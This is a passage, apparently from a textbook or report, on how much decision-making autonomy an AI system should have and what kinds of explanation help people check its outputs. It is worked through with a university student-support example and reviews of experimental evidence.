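*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with the first problem by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For student 17, the system collects her log-ins and missed assignments, turns them into a 70% risk, selects tutoring and sends the e-mail.

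All three versions fully automate the first two stages. The recommending version also proposes a choice, but the officer makes the final decision and carries it out. The other two versions also automate the action, one after a click and the other after a deadline. The failure to find the international student happened in the analysis stage, so an approval step at a later stage would not have prevented it.

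The four stages suit a task that runs once from beginning to end. But an agent built on a language model may search, draw a conclusion, send a message, read the reply and search again, so each action can determine what information it has for the next. A designer can still assign a level to each stage, but has to set those levels for every kind of action the agent can take. The stages also describe little of what the person does while the agent works.

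### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues instead base their five levels of autonomy on the person's role. The levels differ in who plans the work and what the user can do when something goes wrong.

| Role | Who does what | Control that the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and works; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any time |
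| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops at obstacles and consequential actions | Can approve or reject at those points |
| Observer | The agent does everything | Can read logs and switch it off |

Suppose the university replaces its early-warning system with an agent that can run the whole tutoring scheme. If the officer is an operator, the agent summarises a record when she asks. As a collaborator, she might handle the students with money problems herself and leave those with missed assignments to the agent. As a consultant, she could tell the agent to treat postal codes with caution, and it would redo the list. As an approver, she would see finished offers before they are sent. As an observer, she would see a log of offers already sent.

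The version that acts unless stopped fits none of the five roles. The officer is not an approver, because she approves nothing, and she is not an observer in Feng and colleagues' sense, because she can cancel a single offer. The meaning of "observer" also varies between papers. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five roles for public authorities and describes an observer who can intervene and who reviews flagged exceptions. A buyer who hears that a product runs at level 5 should therefore ask which controls the user has.

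Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run. To find that level, testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached a chosen success rate. This proposal seems to conflict with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a weak agent that needs rescuing and a strong agent that its developers built to ask for help could both receive the same low level. For the university these are very different products, since only the strong agent would work well without asking for help.

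Safin and Balta also consider whether an action can be undone, which all three scales leave out. They treat this as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, once a student has read an e-mail saying that the university thinks she may drop out, that cannot be undone, even if the officer approved the e-mail. They separate writes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions. They would also let an agent run with very little supervision if it can only read and posts its findings to an internal page. They based this guidance on worked examples and did not test it on users.

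### What more automation does to people

More automation should help while the system works and hurt when it stops working, because the person has lost track of the task (the out-of-the-loop problem). Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and again by results, with versions tied if their results did not differ significantly. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

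| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

The signs are as expected, but the evidence for the drawbacks is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can only detect an effect in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, only one of the four results, the benefit in normal operation, would remain significant. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a version that slows the operator by two seconds counts the same as one that slows the operator by two minutes.

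Onnasch and colleagues' most useful finding for designers concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared versions on either side of this step, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. For the university, the step lies between showing "70% risk" and showing "offer tutoring". Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose for themselves stay aware enough to take over, and they recommend involving people in choosing and acting wherever recovery matters. The recommendation is reasonable, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure recovery. Two of the meta-analysis's four authors had also worked on both of those experiments.

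In one of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the drawback of automation appeared at a later stage, when the action is carried out. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked, they benefited most when the computer carried out the action for them. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the action themselves recovered less well.

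The strongest criticism comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation improved performance under normal conditions once, worsened it once and made no significant difference twice. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Automating more of the operating procedures left performance unchanged and increased the operators' situation awareness.

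They conclude that the levels may predict what students do in simple laboratory tasks but are a poor guide to complex work. They also quote a report for the US aviation regulator, which describes airlines that wrote fixed levels into their policies and later dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off can make it useful for design. Neither side has much data on experts. Five experiments with different tasks show that the pattern isn't universal, but they are too few to show that it doesn't hold for experts.

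The disagreement may be partly due to what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware than manual drivers. Operators in a nuclear simulator have no such distractions, but the officer does, because the university bought the system so that she could spend her time with students.

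These results apply only partly to the language-model agents of 2026. In the recovery tests, the automation broke down completely and participants had to do the task by hand. An agent that misreads a record usually carries on and produces an offer that looks like any other. The difficulty for the person is then noticing that something is wrong, which can be tested by planting errors but not by simulating a breakdown.

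### Letting people adjust the output

A designer can also let the system decide and give the person a limited right to change the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report the best-known experiments on this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 288 participants forecast students' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test. They could earn more by being accurate, and chose beforehand whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The experimenters told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

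When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a second experiment, people were about equally willing to use the model whether the limit was ten, five or two percentiles. They apparently wanted some control but cared little how much they had. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more inclined to think the model forecast better than they did.

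Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better forecasts, so slight control did more than make people feel better. They improved because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were. The adjustments themselves could have helped very little, because they were limited to two percentiles. Someone who moved every forecast in the right direction would still have been off by at least 15.5 percentiles on average.

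The university would get the same result if it let the officer move risk scores by up to five points. Only students between 45% and 55% could then cross the 50% threshold. A student at 62% who is managing well would stay on the list whatever the officer knew about her, and the international student would stay off it. The officer might accept the list more readily, but that helps only while the system is more accurate than she is. Slight control can therefore get people to use a system that has already proved more accurate, but it doesn't protect against the system's mistakes. To guard against those, the officer needs to be able to remove any student from the list and add any other.

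### Splitting cases by confidence

So far the system has had the same autonomy in every case. It could instead decide only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. For example, if it were highly confident about 600 of 1,000 student records, it would decide those 600 and a person would decide the other 400.

| | 600 high-confidence cases | 400 low-confidence cases | Total right |
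|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% = 570 | 65% = 260 | 830 |
| Person alone | 80% = 480 | 75% = 300 | 780 |
| Split | AI: 570 | Person: 300 | 870 |

The split gets 40 more cases right than the AI alone, which is human-AI synergy, and the officer reads 400 records instead of 1,000. The gain comes entirely from giving her the 400 cases on which she is better than the AI, since neither has become more accurate.

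This gain is also easy to lose. Suppose the officer sees the AI's answers on the hard cases, where it is right 65% of the time, and adopts some of its mistakes. Her accuracy there might fall from 75% to 68%. She would then get 272 of them right, 28 fewer than without the advice, and the split would score 842, losing 70% of the gain. If her accuracy fell to 65%, she would add nothing. Such a loss is plausible, given that Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found human-AI pairs doing worse on average than the better of the two alone.

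Where to divide the cases depends on the accuracy of both the AI and the officer. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of one half of the 400 hard cases and 55% of the other half, while the officer is right on 75% of both. The university can give the first 200 to the AI as well and still expect 870 right answers, with half the work for the officer. A fixed rule such as "send her everything below 90% confidence" would not produce this split, because it ignores her accuracy.

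The method also depends on calibration, meaning that the system is right 95% of the time when it claims 95% confidence. Even then, it gets 30 of the 600 easy cases wrong, and no person sees them. The international student is likely to be one of these, since the model was sure that he would succeed. If the university changed its courses and accuracy on the easy cases fell to 85%, the number of unseen errors would rise to 90. The split would still score 810, ahead of the officer's 780, so anyone watching only the total could easily miss the harm to those students.

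The officer could detect a drop in accuracy by checking a random 60 of the 600 easy cases. She should find about three errors if the system is 95% accurate and about nine if it is 85% accurate. Seven or more errors would be a reason to stop relying on the system for these cases, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if its accuracy were still 95%. With students, though, the check may have to wait until the end of the year, when the university knows who left.

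Experiments suggest that the system, rather than the person, should choose who decides each case. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI classify images. Together they did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, even people who were not very good at the task. There was no such gain when people chose which images to pass to the AI. They were willing to delegate and followed a sensible strategy, but they misjudged which images they could classify correctly themselves. Hornbæk's *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* summarises an experiment by Roy and colleagues with a simulated crane, in which people's choice to use automation depended on how accurate they thought it was and how easy they found the task by hand. An officer who chooses which cases to delegate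 may keep those that feel easy, including some that the system would decide better.

Images have right answers and classifying them harms nobody, so these results support the principle more than any particular threshold for student support. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways for an agent to hand work back to a person. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step every time, while escalation lets the agent stop when its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Escalation saves more of the person's time but fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Actions whose errors must never go unnoticed therefore need a checkpoint.

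### A procedure for choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a level of automation first by how it affects people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The procedure below turns these criteria into steps a university could follow, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **List the decisions and actions separately.** For the tutoring scheme, they include selecting students, choosing the kind of support, reserving a place and sending the e-mail. For each, write down what happens if the officer does nothing for a week.
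2. **Compare accuracy on the same cases.** Where the officer is better, the system should gather and analyse information and leave the choice to her. Where the system is better, it can choose. Where it depends on the case, split the cases by confidence and keep checking a random sample of the easy ones.
3. **Find out what it costs to undo each action.** Releasing a reserved place takes a minute, but nobody can unsend an e-mail. Often the designer can divide an action so that the system does the reversible part alone.
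4. **Compare the time available with the time a proper check takes.** If forty records take the officer six hours and she has one hour on Friday, an approval step will produce either late offers or unread ones. A veto period has to outlast her longest ordinary absence.
5. **Weigh a missed error against a blocked good action.** Review is worthwhile if (errors stopped × harm of each) is greater than (sound actions blocked × harm of each) plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

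The last step can give surprising results. In the test with planted errors, the officer stopped 7 of 20 wrong offers but also cancelled 9 of 180 sound ones. Even ignoring the time it takes, her review would do more good than harm only if making a wrong offer were at least 1.3 times as harmful as cancelling a sound one. For tutoring it probably isn't, because a student who doesn't need a place can decline it, while one who needs it and never hears of it may leave. If the same system withdrew financial aid, a wrong action could force a student out, so a review with the same results would easily be worthwhile.

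| Result of the steps | Where to start |
|---|---|
| The person is more accurate | The AI gathers and analyses; the person chooses |
| The AI is more accurate, errors are costly or hard to undo, and there is time to check | The AI acts after approval |
| The AI is more accurate, and errors are cheap and easy to undo | The AI acts unless stopped, or acts and reports |
| The AI is more accurate, errors are costly, and there is no time to check | The AI acts only within narrow limits set in advance, or not at all |

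For the tutoring scheme, this points to a system that reserves places by itself and sends offers unless the officer stops them. The officer would also look for students missing from the list, which the software can't do. Before raising the level of autonomy any further, the university should repeat the planted-error test at the new level, since the officer's old results came from a different job.

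Signs that the system has too much autonomy include planted errors getting through, random checks finding more mistakes than the stated confidence allows, and students reporting wrong offers before staff do. It is also a bad sign if the officer can't produce a usable list when the software is down for a day, or if the approval rate rises while she spends less time on each record.

The AI has too little autonomy when offers arrive after the deadline for dropping a course, when the officer's corrections are wrong more often than right, or when she spends the week confirming reservations that anyone could reverse in a minute. Letting the AI make those reservations without her approval would give her more time to read the records of students the model did not flag.

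## Choosing the kind of explanation

After the university settles how much its early-warning system decides, it must choose what explanation the officer sees with each output. Here, the system only recommends and the officer makes every choice, so only the explanation varies. Software produces the six kinds of explanation in different ways, and a reader who doesn't know how an explanation was produced can easily mistake it for something else.

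### Feature attribution

A feature attribution describes which inputs moved a particular output and by how much. LIME and SHAP are especially common methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the gap between this student's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

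Student 17's attribution started from the average risk of 30%, added 25 points for missed assignments and 20 for log-ins, and subtracted 5 for grades. The software calculates figures like these by keeping some of the student's inputs, filling in the rest with other students' values, and averaging the model's outputs. In this fictional model, the grades always subtract 5 points, so the calculation can leave them until last.

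| What the model knows | Risk, before the 5 points for grades |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 30% |
| Only the missed assignments | 45% |
| Only the drop in log-ins | 40% |
| Both | 75% |

The missed assignments add 15 points if they are included first (45 − 30) and 35 if the log-ins are already included (75 − 40). Their Shapley value is the average, (15 + 35) ÷ 2 = 25. The log-ins add 10 or 30 points, for an average of 20. The total is 30 + 25 + 20 − 5 = 70, the score on the officer's list.

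The arithmetic is correct, but the officer may misread it. She might take "+25" for the assignments to mean that the student would be at 45% without that problem. The model would output 35%, because 20 of the points come from the two problems occurring together and the method splits those points evenly. An attribution divides up an existing score and doesn't predict what happens when an input changes. It also doesn't explain why the student is struggling, since it describes the model. To use it well, the officer has to know what each input means and whether the model gives it an appropriate weight.

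### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes how the record would have had to differ for the score to cross the threshold. The software searches for the smallest such change. In the model above, handing in both assignments would have put student 17 at 35%, and logging in as usual would have put her at 40%. Either change would have taken her off the list, so both counterfactuals are true, but the officer may see only one.

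Which one she sees depends on how the software measures the size of a change. Somebody had to decide whether two assignments are a bigger change than two weeks of log-ins, and the screen doesn't show that decision. If the designer sets no limits, the search can also return changes that nobody can make, such as "had her parents gone to college". The reader has to imagine a second record and compare it with the real one, which is more work than reading a list of weights. The sentence also suggests a single cause, although in this case the software raised the flag only because both problems were present.

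### Examples, rules, contrasts and general accounts

Example-based explanations show what happened in similar cases. The software uses a measure of similarity to find the students most like the current one. These explanations are persuasive because they are easy to understand. When the officer reads that seven of the ten most similar students left, the figure seems to confirm the 70% risk, but with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The similarity measure may also leave out an important factor. If it ignores language, the students "most like" the international student may all have studied in their mother tongue. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier user study in which examples made a model's wrong outputs seem less wrong.

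A deductive explanation shows which rule requires a decision. If the system runs on rules, the software only has to print the rule and the facts that satisfy it. The officer can then check whether the facts are true and whether the rule ought to cover this student. Her check can succeed even if the rule is poor. A student who spends 16 days in hospital also goes 14 days without logging in, and the derivation doesn't show how often the rule picks the wrong person.

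Contrastive explanations answer "Why this rather than that?" *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how software can produce them for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that follow a tree of goals and plans. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop. If the question is why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the software drops every reason that doesn't distinguish the two options. Two reasons remain: the agent's own card was available, and it ranks using its own card above borrowing one.

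Contrastive explanations save a great deal of reading. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that once the full explanation went beyond about ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. The risk is that the explanation compares the system's choice with the wrong alternative. If an officer wants to know whether a student needed help at all, an explanation of why the system chose tutoring instead of financial-aid counselling doesn't answer her question, even if it is correct.

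Global explanations describe how the system usually works. The software can average the feature attributions over all students, or fit a simpler model that imitates the real one. The reader must then apply this general description to a particular case. Averages hide inputs that matter a great deal for only a few people. If one student in twenty is international, international status may rank near the bottom of the list even if it decides the outcome for every international student.

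### What explanations add to accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the broadest test so far of whether people decide better with some explanation strategies than with others. The meta-analysis pools 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. All of them used classification tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag excluded within-person experiments because the effects of one condition can carry over to the next.

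AI advice with explanations beat no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76) in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. But most of that gain comes from the AI's answer. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, AI advice with explanations beat AI advice without them by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of officers' scores is ten percentage points, 0.52 equals about five points of accuracy and 0.09 about one.

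An effect that small also helps explain why single experiments contradict each other. By the rule of thumb of 16 ÷ d², a study would need almost 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But Haag estimates that half of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and most of that half comes from five unusual comparisons out of 68. Without those five, the results are much more consistent, and the average barely changes, to 0.10.

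The quality of the studies matters more. Haag and an assistant rated each experiment for risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment and selective reporting.

| Experiments | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
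| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations, and the difference between the risk levels is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk of bias, but without them the average gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. For the studies with some concerns, Haag reports a p-value of 0.02 but an interval that includes zero, which is inconsistent, so that result deserves little weight. Haag also rated the studies leniently, counting an experiment as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan. In the comparison with unaided people, by contrast, the low-risk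 studies reported the larger gains. The evidence therefore looks solid for the benefit of AI advice, but not for the added benefit of explaining it.

In the last three rows, feature attribution is the only type with a significant gain of its own, but the three types don't differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). The 0.11 gain is therefore not a good reason for the university to pick feature attribution, though the results don't show that the types are interchangeable either. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a real benefit and real harm. The categories are also broad. Haag's counterfactual group includes "anchors", which state what could change *without* altering the output, and his feature attribution group mixes global and local explanations.

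### Cognitive fit, and what accuracy leaves out

Haag interprets the result using cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991. According to the theory, people solve a problem well when the form of the information matches the mental work the problem requires. Otherwise, they must first translate the information, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. One kind of explanation could therefore help with one task and hinder another, and the average effect over many tasks would be near zero.

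He finds support in a few earlier experiments. In Herm's experiment on classifying medical images, people used less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the model gave its answer than with explanations of how the model works or what would change the output. Bauer and colleagues found that "why" explanations in an investment task changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

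This is a plausible account of the data, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it. Haag had no measure of how well each explanation suited its task, and anyone who judges the fit after seeing the results can always find a fit. A proper test would predict in advance that the better type of explanation changes with the task. The officer, for instance, has to decide whether each student's flag is right and which kind of help to offer. If the theory holds, feature attributions should help her more with the first decision and contrastive explanations more with the second. No experiment in the meta-analysis was designed to test this.

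The university also wants more than accuracy from an explanation. Haag lists decision time, mental effort, confidence, well-judged trust and long-term learning among the outcomes his analysis could not cover. He excluded experiments in which people saw the explanation only after finishing a case, when a new officer might learn most from it. A college may owe student 17 an honest reason for the e-mail even if that reason never improves a decision.

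Reliance can also change without changing average accuracy, as with Designs A and B, which were equally accurate. If examples persuade people more than feature weights do, they will lead some officers who were wrong and some who were right to switch to the AI's answer, and average accuracy may stay the same.

### Differences in reliance, preference and belief

Experiments that measure more than accuracy do find differences between strategies. Cau and colleagues ran two, one with 659 people who identified handwritten digits and one with 665 who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Each participant saw either no explanation or one that used inductive reasoning (from particular cases to a conclusion), deductive reasoning (from a rule to the case), or abductive reasoning (from the facts to whatever would best account for them). Cau and colleagues also varied how certain the model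 was, how hard the item was for people, and whether the model was right.

The inductive style was the most persuasive in both experiments, even when the AI was wrong, and it led to overreliance. The effects of the other two styles depended on the material and on the model's uncertainty, so neither is a safe general alternative. Participants in both experiments relied mainly on the digit or the review itself. This is reassuring, but the officer can't tell whether a student will leave as easily as anyone can read a digit.

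Leaving things out can also make an explanation more persuasive. In *Humans in XAI* (2024), 742 people chose between safer and riskier lotteries with advice from a computer character called Floka. Those who received a "guided" explanation, which gave only the crucial points, followed the advice more than those who received a complete one. In some comparisons, so did people who got no explanation. Explanations that raised reliance didn't necessarily raise trust. The right lottery depends partly on how much risk a person likes to take, so the experiment can't show which explanation improves decisions. Similarly, if a university shortens its explanations and more offers are approved, the increase doesn't show whether the decisions are better.

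People's preferences point the other way. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 people one of six short stories in which an AI system had decided something about them, such as refusing a loan, diagnosing a heart condition or recommending a film. They ranked six explanations of that decision:

- a complete list of causes;
- a counterfactual;
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite result;
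- a contrast with the person's own past;
- two versions of a comparison with similar people, one brief and one thorough.

Participants rated the complete list highest overall on every quality, including trustworthiness and usefulness. They found it harder to pick out what was important in it, but said it helped them understand the most. But in the story about a refused loan, they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant best. In the story where a driving app predicted a late arrival, a contrast with the person's usual journey did about as well as the complete list. Some participants disliked any comparison with other people, while others asked for it.

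Everyone in this study imagined being the person the decision was about, and nobody had to make a decision. The findings therefore apply more to the letter to student 17 than to the officer's screen, and they concern what people like to read.

Winikoff's experiment shows how far people's liking for an explanation can diverge from its effect. He compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, and analysed responses from 104 people after removing inattentive or inconsistent ones. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both machines (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale). They also made people more confident that the machine had done the right thing, but only in two of the six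 scenarios.

Participants later saw both kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. In the third scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake, which few people would have expected it to do, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Despite this preference for the full explanation, participants who had received it in the third and fourth scenarios were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated reasons lower confidence. A simpler possibility is that six reasons give a reader more to disagree with than none.

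"Worse than no explanation" here means that people had less belief in machines that Winikoff regards as trustworthy. He didn't measure decisions or test machines that made mistakes, where the same doubt would have been useful. His results support letting the officer name the alternative she has in mind, but they don't justify removing full explanations from a system that makes mistakes.

### Evidence for every option

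All these explanations justify an answer that the system has already given. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes what he calls evaluative AI, in which the system need not recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person decides which options to examine and when, and asks for the evidence for and against each.

Evaluative support both changes the explanation and lowers the AI's autonomy. The system still gathers and analyses the information, but it no longer proposes a choice. On the ten-level scale, the system moves from level 4, which recommends one option, to level 3 or 2. Researchers who compare evaluative support with ordinary recommendations therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the explanation.

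For student 17, the officer could ask in turn about tutoring, financial-aid counselling and no help. She could also ask about a student who isn't on the list, such as the international student, but she would have to think of him first. Although he has no flag for the system to explain, there is evidence about him as there is about anyone else.

The evidence needs a common unit, and one candidate is the weight of evidence. For an option h and a fact x, it is

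weight = log [ P(x given h) ÷ P(x given not h) ].

Suppose 60% of past students who needed tutoring had missed two assignments by this week, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.10, is the weight of this fact in favour of tutoring. Log-ins had dropped for 50% of the students who needed tutoring and 25% of the others, which gives a weight of 0.69. Good school grades were found in 30% of those who needed tutoring and 60% of the others, which gives a weight of −0.69. The weights add up to 1.10, so the three facts together triple the odds that a student needs tutoring.

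Whether that is decisive depends on the starting odds. If one flagged student in five needs tutoring, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability is still 43%. A screen that shows the evidence without the starting odds will make rare needs look common. Adding the weights also assumes that the facts are independent within each group. Students who stop logging in tend to miss assignments as well, so the sum partly counts the same problem twice.

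Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* with 302 people recruited online. Each judged whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six facts about each house. Participants didn't know that the model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The other two groups didn't see the prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence for all three price levels.

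| Outcome | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for one hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident only when they are right. A right answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04, and a wrong one scores 0.64. The group with evidence for all three prices did significantly better than the other two groups.

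The middle column separates the effect of hiding the prediction from the effect of adding evidence for the other two prices. Hiding the prediction cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points but more than doubled the rejection of right ones. Adding the evidence then reduced that rejection from 41% to 24% without increasing agreement with wrong predictions. So most of the protection against the model's errors came from the lower autonomy.

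How widely the result applies depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the model were right about 80% of houses, the same rates would give at most 71% right answers with the prediction and 70% with evidence for all three prices, assuming that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price. Both groups would do worse than the model alone. Under the same assumption, evaluative support gives more right answers than the prediction only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. Evaluative support therefore suits an AI that is often wrong, or decisions in which accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one.

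Control and effort are harder to judge. With evaluative support, people departed from 47% of wrong predictions, compared with 26% when they saw the prediction, which suggests that evaluative support gave them more actual control. Completion times didn't differ significantly, although equal time doesn't prove equal effort. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) explains that decisions might become slower and more tiring when people call up the evidence themselves, because they must decide each time whether to look. They can also save time by not looking at any of it.

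In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more, and noticed when two prices were almost equally well supported. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction tended to ignore it and judge by the house itself. But for one house whose true price was high, the evidence pointed clearly to medium and strongly against high, and every participant chose medium. Withholding a model's recommendation doesn't protect people from its mistakes if the evidence they see comes from the same model.

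Nobody yet knows whether professionals would respond in the same way. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) had 11 physicians and 10 medical students use two systems to diagnose forearm fractures in children. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for them, and the other let users test several possibilities. A quarter of the prepared cases contained wrong advice. The effect of switching systems didn't differ significantly between physicians and students on any measure, but with groups this small, the study was likely to detect only a difference of well over one standard deviation.

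### Matching the explanation to the work

The choice of explanation should depend first on the decision the reader has to make. An officer checking whether a flag is right, an officer choosing between two kinds of help, and a student reading the letter each need a different explanation. The choice should also depend on how much time the reader has. An officer with forty records and one hour has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to read three weights but not the evidence on three options. Finally, it should depend on what the reader already knows. Feature weights are useful to someone who knows what the inputs mean, but a new colleague may have to accept them without being able to judge them.

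The table gives a starting point for each situation and separates what experiments have tested from what is inference.

| Situation | Start with | Tested | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case, and the AI is more accurate than the reader | The bare answer, with the record one click away | Explanations add little accuracy on average in classification tasks | That skipping them saves useful time |
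| Is this flag right? The reader knows the inputs | Feature attribution | A gain of 0.11, not reliably larger than for other types | That knowing the inputs makes the difference |
| Which of several options? There is time, and the AI is often wrong | Evidence for and against each | Better judgement of house prices by lay people | That it helps professionals |
| Why not the option I had in mind? | A contrastive answer, with the reader naming the option | More trust than a full explanation | That it improves decisions |
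| The person affected wants to know what to change | A counterfactual that includes only things they can change | People liked counterfactuals after a refused loan | That following one improves the outcome |
| A policy dictates the answer | The rule and the facts | Mixed effects in digit and review tasks | That staff can spot a wrong fact or an exception |
| A newcomer is learning what cases look like | Examples, including some that ended differently | Inductive explanations led to overreliance | That mixed examples reduce it |

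Global explanations belong in training and documentation rather than beside each case, because they are the same for every case. This recommendation is also an inference. So is the advice to start with the AI's answer alone and add an explanation only if it proves useful, although Haag's results support that advice.

The university can't settle the matter by measuring its own staff's accuracy, because a dozen officers are too few to detect a gain of 0.09. It can track how long they take, whether they open the record, and how many planted errors they stop with each version, since differences in reliance tend to be larger than differences in accuracy. In the house-price experiment, agreement with wrong predictions fell by about 0.9 standard deviations, while the Brier score improved by about 0.3.

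The table is a weaker guide for the language-model agents of 2026. These agents can write an explanation in any of the six styles on request, so the effort of producing one now hardly matters. Winikoff's software takes its reasons from the same tree of goals that determined the action. A language model that explains an action afterwards generates new text, and the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced the action. It can also write a convincing case for any option the officer names. Evidence for and against each kind of help is therefore more useful if every item links to an entry in the student's record, so the officer can check that the two assignments are missing.

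## Making explanations useful for catching errors

Few of the explanations researchers have tested are as easy to check as links to a student's record. Most describe what influenced the AI's answer, and people who read them tend to accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones.

### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out to fix a weakness in earlier studies. Explanations had often raised people's accuracy in those studies, but the AI was far more accurate than the participants, who could score higher simply by agreeing with it more often. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

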